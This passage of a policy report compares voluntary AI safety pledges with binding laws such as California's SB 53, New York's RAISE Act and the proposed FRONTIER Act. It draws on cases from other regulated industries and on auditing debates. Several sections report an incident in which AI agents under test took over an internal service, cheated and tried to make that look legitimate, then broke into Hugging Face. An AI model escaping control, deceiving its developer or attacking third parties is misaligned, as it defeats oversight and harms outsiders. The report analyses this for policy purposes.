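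Cato points out the same lack of limits from the companies' side. The accord does not specify which sanctions the government may use, whether a good audit protects a company, or whether officials could respond to a breach with a measure as drastic as the export order against Anthropic. Vague voluntary arrangements can give the president too much power over companies while still leaving the public with too little.

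### When a pledge takes the place of a law

A pledge can also do harm by making a better law less likely. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) presents an economic model of how this happens. In the model, citizens campaign for a law only if they expect its benefits to outweigh the time and money the campaign takes. Companies can therefore prevent a campaign by making enough voluntary improvements that the remaining benefits of a law would not justify one.

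Suppose a strict law would be worth 10 to the public and the campaign to pass it would cost 4, for a net gain of 6. If the companies then volunteer precautions worth 7, the law would add only 3. That is less than the campaign would cost, so nobody campaigns. The public ends up with 7, more than the 6 it would have had with the law.

Maxwell and his colleagues identified conditions under which firms that forestall regulation by regulating themselves leave everybody better off, once the costs of political conflict are included. They also found that firms reduced their toxic releases when the threat of regulation, measured by membership in conservation groups, was greater.

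Voluntary precautions can replace a law only if they are real. If people believe the precautions are worth 7 when they are actually worth 2, they still won't campaign for a law, and they end up with 2 instead of 6. People could easily make this mistake about frontier AI, since Wang and colleagues often could not tell from public documents whether a company had kept its 2023 pledge. A promise that is harder to check is more likely to prevent a law without providing the same protection.

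There is little sign so far that voluntary commitments have prevented binding rules on AI. President Biden issued a compulsory order within months of the 2023 pledges. Congress had already failed to legislate before the 2026 accord, so the accord cannot explain that failure, though it could explain a future one. Cato notes that the accord's internal controls and outside audits resemble some of the proposals in Congress. In the 2027 debates, a member could use this resemblance to argue either that the companies have already accepted most of a bill and should not object to it, or that the bill is now unnecessary.

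In the model, companies volunteer precautions because they fear a law. If Congress blocked state laws and put nothing in their place, it would also remove a reason for companies to keep their voluntary commitments, an implication that defenders of self-governance tend to overlook.

### The chemical industry's experiment without sanctions

Other industries have tried self-regulation long enough to produce evidence, and they usually start when they are in trouble. According to Jennifer Nash, who studied the environmental codes of American trade associations, such codes emerged only in industries that citizens and officials saw as untrustworthy or inherently unsafe.

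Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, lists three ways self-regulation schemes go wrong. Poor performers may join to hide among better companies, which economists call adverse selection. Members may skip the work they agreed to do because nobody can see whether they did it, which is moral hazard. And companies may free ride, benefiting from the industry's improved reputation without contributing to it.

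The best-known test is Responsible Care, a programme the Chemical Manufacturers Association started in 1989. The industry's reputation had collapsed after the Union Carbide disaster in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. During the 1980s, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent. Every member had to adopt the programme's six codes, which contained over 100 management practices.

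In some ways the codes resembled AI safety frameworks. They required companies to run certain programmes but set no limits on pollution, and each company chose its own targets. Members graded their own progress once a year, and no outsider had to check. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company for persistent violations but never had.

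King and Lenox tested whether members became cleaner. Federal law requires factories above a certain size to report their toxic chemical releases every year, so King and Lenox could compare members with non-members. They followed 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, and weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity. They estimated how much a facility of a given size and type would normally release, and scored each facility by how far its releases were above or below that level.

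Members of Responsible Care were dirtier than comparable non-members when the programme began, and they reduced their relative emissions more slowly afterwards. Toxic releases across the industry fell by nearly half over the period. Progress sped up after 1990 because non-members improved faster, while members improved no faster than they had before the programme existed.

The finding that members improved more slowly disappeared when King and Lenox used a stricter method that compares each firm with itself over time, although this method could reveal little because few firms joined or left during the study. They therefore warn against concluding that the programme did harm, and are more confident that it gave members no advantage over non-members. They add that members may have looked dirtier because they reported their emissions more accurately, and that the programme may have helped in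 ways that emissions data do not show, such as by preventing accidents.

King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may also have drawn attention to the firms that had not joined and pushed them to clean up. Lenox later gave public pressure and more efficient production as the main reasons for the industry's progress, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). The same article quotes the industry's reply that it had replaced the old codes with a new management system and a compulsory security programme that included third-party verification.

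That reply is a substantial concession, since it relies on outside checks that the programme's original version lacked. King similarly writes in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that effective programmes discipline their members through pressure from non-governmental organisations or the threat of government regulation, and that they need clear and impartial evaluation, often by third parties.

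Like Responsible Care, a voluntary AI programme with self-chosen targets, self-assessment and no penalties could attract most of the industry's big names without making them improve any faster. The 2026 accord is better designed than Responsible Care was in its early years, because it requires an outside auditor. The comparison is weaker on industry size, because a handful of frontier developers can watch each other more easily than 1,500 chemical firms could.

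The other difference is that AI companies' pledges are harder to check. King and Lenox could test the industry's claims only because a federal law required both members and non-members to publish comparable figures. No such figures exist for frontier AI, so if AI companies' pledges were failing in the same way, researchers might not be able to show it.

### When promises are more than symbolic

*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) examines when an industrial facility's commitment to police itself led to better compliance practices and results. It covers US facilities that were subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003.

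Facilities were more likely to follow through on their commitments if regulators closely watched them and their competitors. Those that had committed without an explicit threat of sanctions were also more likely to follow through. Facilities with poor compliance records, which most need to change, were significantly less likely to do so. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace enforcement based on deterrence.

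The finding about threats seems to conflict with the game, in which a penalty makes companies behave better. A plausible explanation is that threats and inspections have different effects. A threatened company will promise almost anything to make the threat go away, including things it does not mean to do. Later inspections make the company worse off for having promised insincerely. In the model's terms, an official who threatens a company into signing a pledge has achieved little unless somebody then raises *p*.

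This comparison is limited because the facilities promised to police their own compliance with pollution limits that were already binding, while frontier developers make pledges on matters that no federal law covers. Short and Toffel's evidence is therefore about promises that supplement a law, and doesn't directly measure how promises work alone. But the promises worked best where a company and its competitors were routinely inspected, and such inspection is mostly missing from frontier AI in the United States.

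### Nuclear operators: the favourable case

The most encouraging example comes from nuclear power. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, American utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* describes INPO's work in detail, and the book's publisher calls that work a "surprising success".

His title refers to the reason the utilities cooperated. The *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, says the industry recognised that any one utility's actions affect all the others. Another serious accident anywhere might have turned the country against every plant. This is close to the assurance game, because a utility that neglected safety endangered its own future as well as the others'.

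INPO also has considerable power over its members. It sends teams that include staff from other utilities to examine plants, and gives each plant a numerical grade. If the managers do not fix a problem, INPO takes it to the company's board. According to slides published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, INPO's pressure can lead to changes of leadership or even a shutdown, and its ratings affect what a plant pays for insurance. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, attributes its success partly to its independence from its members and the regulator.

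This authority took time to develop. Some members challenged INPO during its first five years, and senior executives responded with a review that strengthened it. A consultant said in E&E News' *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that INPO's oversight now "goes well beyond what the NRC does".

But INPO has always operated alongside a federal regulator, the NRC. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1991), a review by Congress's audit office, found that the industry did not create INPO to supplant the NRC and that INPO had no legal authority over utilities. According to the full GAO report, the NRC licenses and inspects plants and can fine their owners. King and Lenox, who borrow Rees's description of the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", report that INPO has twice shown the NRC its assessment of a plant. The NRC then made its own inspections and, in one case, ordered a shutdown.

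| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO | White House accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks members | Members assess themselves | Teams from INPO and other utilities | An auditor each company chooses |
| What a failing member faces | Expulsion, which the association never used | Pressure on its board, dearer insurance, possible referral to the regulator | No stated penalty |
| Regulator behind the scheme | None that enforced the codes | One that can fine owners and shut plants | None that supervises compliance |
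| Competition between members | Strong | Limited by regulation | Strong |

INPO's contribution to the industry's safety record is hard to isolate because the NRC regulated the same plants throughout. Conditions also favoured self-regulation because government regulation limited economic competition between utilities, so a plant that spent more on safety was unlikely to lose customers to one that spent less. AI companies have no such protection, but they share some of the utilities' motive, since a disaster caused by one company's model would probably bring strict rules for all of them.

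AI companies cannot easily copy the methods of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) on their own. INPO keeps its reports confidential, which encourages plant staff to be frank. The public can tolerate this because government inspectors also visit the plants. If an AI company were audited confidentially without government inspection, people would have to trust an auditor they did not choose, without being able to read the report.

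After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, a White House commission considered recommending a body like INPO for offshore drilling. Claims Journal (2010) reported that the commission's co-chairman, Bill Reilly, wanted any such body in addition to strong federal regulation.

Every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs to INPO, but several nuclear start-ups are reluctant to join, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *A Critical Moment For The Nuclear Safety Policeman*. Those start-ups will still need a licence from the NRC to run a reactor, whereas a new AI developer that declines to join the White House accord needs no federal licence to train or release a model.

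## What binding rules require that promises do not

A promise about AI safety can gain legal force in two main ways. A regulator can treat a broken promise as deception, or a legislature can order companies to publish their safety rules and follow them. In both cases the company still chooses most of what it promises. Some laws go further and set a standard that companies' safeguards must meet, or let officials take a dangerous model off the market. The European Union has such a law, but in the United States such provisions exist mainly in bills that Congress has not passed.

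### When a broken promise counts as deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Under its 1983 policy statement, a company deceives people if it says or omits something likely to mislead customers who act reasonably. The statement or omission must also be material, meaning likely to affect what customers buy or do. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead.

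The FTC's authority over deception works best for plain factual claims. If a company falsely told its customers that outsiders had tested a model for hacking ability, the FTC would have a fairly simple case. It would struggle to bring one over the vaguer goals in the 2023 pledge, such as protecting children. A company can also withdraw a promise openly, as Anthropic did with its pause commitment, and it is hard to argue that the old policy deceived customers who can read the new one.

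The usual remedy is an order, normally agreed in a settlement, that forbids further deception and often requires outside assessments for up to 20 years. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deception, but it can seek penalties if the company violates the order. Facebook settled charges about its privacy promises in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for breaking the resulting order. The FTC would probably have to act against an AI company twice before it could collect a fine, though the fine could be far larger than any in the state laws.

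On 30 September 2026 an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. Axios reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach. Investigations often end without charges. The FTC's chairman also helps lead the federal task force carrying out the White House accord, so he could have to enforce promises that he is also helping the companies keep.

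On 1 July the FTC voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a policy statement under which federal law would displace a law like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast. Colorado's act was not a frontier safety law, and it is unclear how far the FTC's theory would reach.

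### A company's own framework as law

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework, whether or not anyone has misled a customer. A large frontier developer is a company that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The operation count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which partly answers Ball's complaint that compute thresholds miss reasoning models.

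The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including its thresholds for dangerous abilities, its safeguards, the security of unreleased model weights, its use of outside assessors and the dangers from models it uses internally. These all concern "catastrophic risk", which SB 53 defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only harm that the model contributes to by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or by escaping control.

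Under SB 53, California's attorney general can seek a penalty from a company that fails to follow its own framework, or that makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its compliance. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. This legal enforcement is the main gain over a voluntary framework. Anthropic's policy allows it to depart from the safeguards it has described if it discloses noteworthy departures, but a company that violates its framework under SB 53 breaks the law even if it discloses the violation.

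But the company still writes the standard, since SB 53 sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be before its developer must hold it back. A company can also weaken its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment about eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, and nothing in the law prevented it. The law requires "a justification for that modification", which could mean a justification for every change or only for the revision as a whole. Under the first reading, a company would have to explain even changes like the smaller promise Zhu found Anthropic had dropped without comment.

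The law may also encourage vagueness, because only a firm promise can lead to a penalty. Stelling and colleagues found many uses of "may consider" and similar wording before SB 53 took effect, so the law did not create the habit, but it gives companies' lawyers another reason to keep it.

Whether a company has violated SB 53 can depend on the wording of its own framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model the company treated as High in hacking ability. The group said OpenAI had not applied the safeguards its framework called for against the model acting on its own. OpenAI denied any violation and said those safeguards were necessary only when a model had both high hacking ability and the ability to work autonomously for long periods. If the attorney general took such a case to court,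 a judge would have to interpret a framework that the company had written and could change.

No penalty under SB 53 was publicly known by early December 2026. The similar laws in New York and Illinois do not take effect until January 2027, so the little American evidence available comes almost entirely from California's first year. Companies file their incident reports confidentially, but from 1 January 2027 California's Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual anonymized summary. The summary may show how many incidents companies reported, but not how many they should have reported.

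### How the laws differ

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) ended up much closer to SB 53 than its drafters had planned. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The final version also lacks the third-party audits in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

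New York kept two features that California lacks. Pozza, Scott and White explain in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that companies must report incidents within 72 hours and that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can make rules under the act. The second feature may matter more, because the office could respond to a change in the technology without waiting for the legislature.

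Illinois enacted SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in early July 2026. It combines New York's 72-hour deadline with the first American requirement that frontier developers undergo annual independent audits, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Auditors check whether the company is following its framework, and the company must publish a redacted report.

| Law | Who it covers | What a company must publish | Incident deadline | Outside check | Maximum penalty | Start date |
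|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties need revenue above $500 million | Safety framework; report on each new model | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent risk of death or serious injury | No compulsory audit | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Broadly the same | Safety framework; report on each new model | 72 hours | No compulsory audit | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 1 January 2027 |
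| Illinois, SB 315 | Broadly the same | Safety framework; report on each new model; redacted audit report | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent risk of death or serious injury | Annual independent audit from 1 January 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Providers that offer such models in the EU; strictest duties where there is "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations | Summary of training data | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | The EU's AI Office can demand documents and test models | 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 |

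The EU's training-compute threshold for its strictest duties is a tenth of the American one. More importantly, Article 55 of the AI Act requires a company to assess *and mitigate* systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms from the most capable models. A company that published an honest but weak framework and followed it would satisfy SB 53 but could still violate the AI Act. The European Commission can also order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, a power that SB 53 does not give California.

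SB 53 requires a company to publish its framework and a summary of its risk assessments on its website. Under the EU's rules, most of the equivalent documents go to the AI Office instead, so the public sees less.

### The European code of practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to companies whose models carry systemic risk. A company that signs it agrees to write a safety framework, decide before release whether the remaining risk is acceptable, send the AI Office a report on the model, and normally bring in independent evaluators.

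The code also sets deadlines for reporting "without undue delay". A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm to health, property or the environment.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral signed the whole code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act. The act's duties still apply to both xAI and Meta. Signatories can cite the code as evidence that they comply, but Meta must demonstrate compliance to the AI Office in some other way, as must xAI on transparency and copyright.

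The code and the White House accord are both voluntary, but a company that ignores the code may have broken the AI Act, whereas ignoring the accord breaks no law. The Commission must also take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. By early December 2026, it had held the power to fine these companies for only four months, and no such fine was publicly known.

### The Hugging Face breach under SB 53

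SB 53 was already in force when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Reports under the law are confidential, so the public cannot tell whether OpenAI filed one. The law would treat the breach roughly as follows:

1. OpenAI has to decide whether the breach is a "critical safety incident". Most of the definition requires death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, and none of these is known to have happened. What remains is a clause on models that deceive their developer to get round its controls, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. The clause excludes tests designed to provoke such deception. The agents wanted to make their cheating look legitimate, and the test was meant to measure hacking, so the clause arguably applies.
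2. If it does, OpenAI has 15 days from discovering the incident to tell the Office of Emergency Services. It connected the attack to its agents on 20 July, which would make the report due by 4 August.
3. The report gives the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model. The office reviews it and may pass it to the governor, the Legislature or the federal government.
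4. The attorney general can compare what OpenAI did with its own framework, which has to cover how the company identifies and responds to such incidents. If staff broke a written procedure when they let the test continue on 27 June, that may be a violation in its own right.
5. OpenAI may not give a misleading account of how it managed the risk. Employees responsible for handling these risks can go to the attorney general if they reasonably believe that the company has broken the law, and OpenAI may not retaliate against them.
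6. If the attorney general sues and wins, the court can impose up to $1 million for each violation.

The deadline depends heavily on what counts as discovery. On 5 July, OpenAI's staff found that agents had taken control of an internal service. If the clock had started then, a 15-day deadline would have fallen on 20 July, a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended, and a 72-hour deadline on 8 July, three days before the attack began. A 72-hour rule might have alerted an official in time, but only if the takeover of an internal service counted as an incident. Under SB 53 it probably would not, because a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury.

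Under a voluntary framework alone, the company decides how serious an incident is, whom to tell and whether its own staff did anything wrong. OpenAI did more than SB 53 requires when it notified Hugging Face and published a report, because the law does not require a company to inform the victim, and the California Legislature exempted incident reports from public records requests.

So SB 53 would have added little to what the public learned about this breach. It would have added an official to whom the company owes a report, a prosecutor who can ask about the decision on 27 June, and legal protection for an employee who thinks the published account is wrong. These matter more when a company would prefer to say nothing. OpenAI had recorded the Australian Medicare breach by 12 August. If that breach had counted as a critical safety incident, the report would have been due by 27 August, two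 weeks before OpenAI emailed Services Australia, although it would have gone to California officials and not to the Australian government.

### The fines beside the revenue

Reuters, citing a source, reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July 2026. At that rate, a company would take in $1 million, the most SB 53 allows for one violation, in about eight minutes, and New York's and Illinois's $3 million in less than half an hour. A hundred maximum fines under SB 53 would total less than one day's revenue. The EU's 3 percent would come to nearly $2 billion, or about 11 days' revenue.

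A company that expected the authorities to catch half of all violations would expect each one to cost it an average of $500,000 in fines under SB 53. The fine alone would therefore deter only violations worth less than that to the company. Releasing a major model a week earlier is probably worth far more.

A small penalty may be enough to enforce most of what SB 53 requires, because filing an incident report or publishing a framework costs a large company very little, especially when a lawsuit by the attorney general would also be embarrassing. The fine is weakest where the framework contains an expensive promise, such as delaying a model until its safeguards are ready. The law makes that promise enforceable, but a company that breaks it would pay only a small fine.

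### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would go well beyond the state laws. Its six sponsors, three from each party, introduced it on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, said in a statement released by Trahan's office that such incidents "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". The bill was still in committee in early December. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in 2027.

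The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three tiers of duties, each of which includes the ones below it:

- Every developer of a model above 10^26 operations publishes a report when it releases one, and reports critical safety incidents to a new under secretary in the Commerce Department.
- A developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years also publishes a framework, follows it and undergoes an annual audit.
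- A developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending over three years also hires a federally licensed body to assess its safeguards continuously.

The bill would fix several weaknesses in SB 53. The under secretary would set minimum requirements for frameworks, so a company could no longer comply by writing an empty one. Any loss of control of a frontier model would count as a critical safety incident, even if nobody was hurt. That would probably cover the Hugging Face breach and the takeover of OpenAI's internal service. The penalty would be up to $1 million per day for each violation, so a violation that lasted a month could cost $30 million.

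The licensed assessors would also judge whether a company's safeguards are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is a substantive standard, but a very loose one. Nobody knows how to compare the benefits of a general-purpose model with a small chance that it helps somebody start an epidemic, and a company that expects enormous benefits could use the standard to justify an enormous risk.

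The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and would expire after 90 days unless the secretary renewed it with a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order. The developer could then go to court. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a wilful violation would be a crime.

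Anthropic got none of these protections when the Commerce Department issued its export directive in June. The bill would make its own procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. But officials might still use export powers by citing another reason, such as keeping American technology away from foreign rivals.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has two weaknesses. Companies would have at least a year after enactment to publish a framework and arrange their first audit, so even if the bill passed in early 2027, they would not have to comply with these duties until 2028. The under secretary could also raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but not lower them. If developers learned to build dangerous models with less than 10^26 operations, Congress would have to amend the law to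 cover those models.

### What would happen to state laws

The dispute over the FRONTIER Act is mostly about preemption of state law. The bill grew out of the Great American AI Act, a wider discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026. That draft would have restricted state AI laws for three years. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who heads Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) that the restriction would turn "the current floor on state AI legislation" into a federal ceiling. A letter from 203 state lawmakers in 42 states warned that the industry would use the preemption clause in court to get state measures struck down.

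Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, a commentary that first appeared in Lawfare, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but judged it worse than nothing as written because its preemption was so sweeping. Bullock wants a federal law, so his objection shows how much a preemption clause can weaken the case for a bill.

The July version is narrower. It bars states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still apply their general laws, regulate the businesses that use AI, protect children and set rules for their own purchases. But Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the clause's targets, and its summary mentions no end date.

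Supporters of a single standard say that companies cannot sensibly follow fifty sets of rules. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, argued at a panel on 1 December that the burden falls hardest on small businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). This argument is fair for AI laws in general but much weaker for frontier safety laws, which mostly apply to companies with revenue above $500 million and so far closely resemble one another. A company could meet the strictest terms of all three state laws with one framework, one audit and a 72-hour deadline.

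CCIA also estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast reports that, under the association's assumptions, roughly $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. The estimate covers all kinds of state AI laws, so it is weak evidence about the three statutes the FRONTIER Act would displace.

Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center replied on the same panel that Congress should find the strongest state protections and match them. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, would let the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, but he opposed the three-year freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI". His own frontier-model bill passed a Utah House committee without dissent early in 2026. It died in the state Senate after the White House wrote that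 it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The administration can therefore stop some state laws without preemption.

On 19 November, after the elections, Trahan released an outline that replaces the clause with floor preemption, but she has not yet released the full text. California's 15-day deadline would give way if the federal deadline were shorter, and Illinois's 72-hour deadline would survive if the federal one were longer. The comparison would be harder if a state required faster reports than the federal law but for fewer kinds of incident. Unless the final text says whether to compare the two laws clause by clause or as a whole, judges will have to decide.

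Floor preemption would keep the states free to respond to new dangers, which seems valuable when Congress is slow. Its political drawback is that it would give up most of what the industry and many Republicans wanted from a federal law. Obernolte had not agreed to the change by the start of December.

### Who would have to justify stopping a model

Anthropic and Senator Bernie Sanders have both proposed laws under which the government could stop a frontier model, and the proposals differ most on who has to prove what.

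In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic gave members of Congress a bill that Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes as an early, private draft. The bill would require large developers to test their models for serious risks, publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers and report major incidents to the Commerce Department. Outside evaluators registered with the department would review each developer regularly and report any imminent danger within 72 hours. The bill would also override some state laws on these subjects.

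The government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would be the only federal agency that could act, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model.

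Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary issues the order and the company challenges it afterwards, whereas under Anthropic's draft the model stays available until the government persuades a judge. Anthropic's preference for involving a judge first is understandable given its experience with the export directive in June, since a judge would probably have asked for more than verbal evidence. But a judge needs time, and a department that depends on the developer and its evaluators for information may have little evidence to present before the harm occurs.

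Baker Botts observes that no incident disclosed so far has caused deaths on a large scale or damage above $1 billion. The power could still have been useful in 2026, because the test concerns foreseeable risk, not past damage. The Hugging Face breach did little lasting harm that is publicly known, but it was good evidence that a model could escape control and attack third parties. The government and the company would hire opposing experts to argue over whether it showed a near-term risk of $1 billion in damage.

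The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced in September 2026, would pause work on the most advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then need the department's approval to deploy those systems. Some violators could face up to 20 years in prison, as Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. The department could also order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet or disable it, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026).

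The bill would permanently ban superintelligence, which it defines as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability or can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Several employees of AI companies endorsed the ban. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, said the most likely outcome of the present course is "an existential catastrophe for humanity."

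If Scholz is right, a prison sentence is not excessive and a fine of $1 million is absurdly small. But the definition of superintelligence is a serious problem for a criminal law. Models already exceed people at many mental tasks and fall short at others, so a developer could not easily know in advance whether its next model would meet the definition. The second half of the definition is closer to what people fear, though testing for it would be difficult and perhaps dangerous. Approval before release is easier to apply than the ban, because a regulator can require an application without first deciding what superintelligence is.

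The ban would also apply only to activity within reach of American law, and the bill calls for international agreements to cover the rest. The bill had little chance of passing in the Republican Congress, and Sanders intends to revive it in January 2027, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

### What the November elections changed

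Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. From January they will choose the committee chairs, decide which bills get a hearing and have subpoena power. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats and outside groups have named AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents as a subject for oversight. A committee could then question OpenAI under oath about decisions that the company excluded from the outside investigators' remit and that no state law had required it to explain publicly.

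There is some public pressure for this. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed a caucus on AI safety. But Democrats have not agreed on how to handle AI. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker, had not ruled out a special House committee on it, and some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdiction.

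Passing a law is harder than holding a hearing. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to get past a filibuster, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans. Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which is 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. Democrats would be up to 31 short in the House and 11 short in the Senate. Trump opposed federal regulation of frontier models throughout the autumn, and his administration's proposed federal standard would limit the states much more than Trahan's would.

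The elections therefore made a strict federal bill more likely to pass the House, but not much more likely to become law before 2029 unless Trump changes his mind or many Republicans break with him. The elections may have done more for state regulation, because Democrats took full control of government in six more states and won the attorney general's office in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027, a few days before the new Congress meets.

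## Outside auditors and embedded evaluators

AI companies and their critics both support outside checks. The White House accord commits its six signatories to using an external auditor or evaluator. It set no deadline, but in December the signatories agreed to hire one by the end of the month. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, and the FRONTIER Act would require them nationally.

Companies want audits because they can show an auditor confidential records without publishing them, and legislators want them because they can check on a company without building a large agency. According to Keith, Utah's Doug Fiefia told a panel in December that the public seems to strongly support mandatory audits, but that Utah lawmakers want to introduce them without expanding government.

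Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that companies cannot earn trust just by publishing more, because some details would help attackers and others mean little without an expert to interpret them. They also doubt that governments could hire enough specialists to do the audits, so they want private auditors to do the work while public authorities set the rules and punish negligence. Several of the 48 authors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which assess AI models and would probably get more work under this plan.

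People who agree that AI companies should be audited can still disagree about almost every aspect of the audit. Even an honest and competent auditor may achieve little if the company chooses what the auditor sees, or if nobody has to act on the findings.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Under the accord, each company picks its own auditor and presumably pays it. Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as examples of what happens when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. AI auditors would find it hard to avoid depending on a few clients because there are few frontier developers. A firm that audited all six signatories and had no other clients would get, on average, a sixth of its income from each.

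The accord does not define "independent", as the National Law Review noted. Avani Desai points out that two companies could both keep the promise with assessments of very different rigour (Desai 2026, *Schellman CEO*). A company could even hire the firm that helped design the controls under review. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited assessments of this kind, so she would probably gain customers from a rule that favoured accredited assessors, but her criticism of the accord's text is correct.

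An evaluator that refuses payment still depends on the company for access. METR's *Featured Research* says the nonprofit takes no compensation for its evaluations, although Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and free use of their models. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know this privileged access "comes at a cost", according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*.

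The investigation of the Hugging Face breach supports her. METR and Redwood Research stood by their findings. Although they were not being paid, they said they had worried about deterring companies from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and this worry affected how they drafted, edited and redacted their report.

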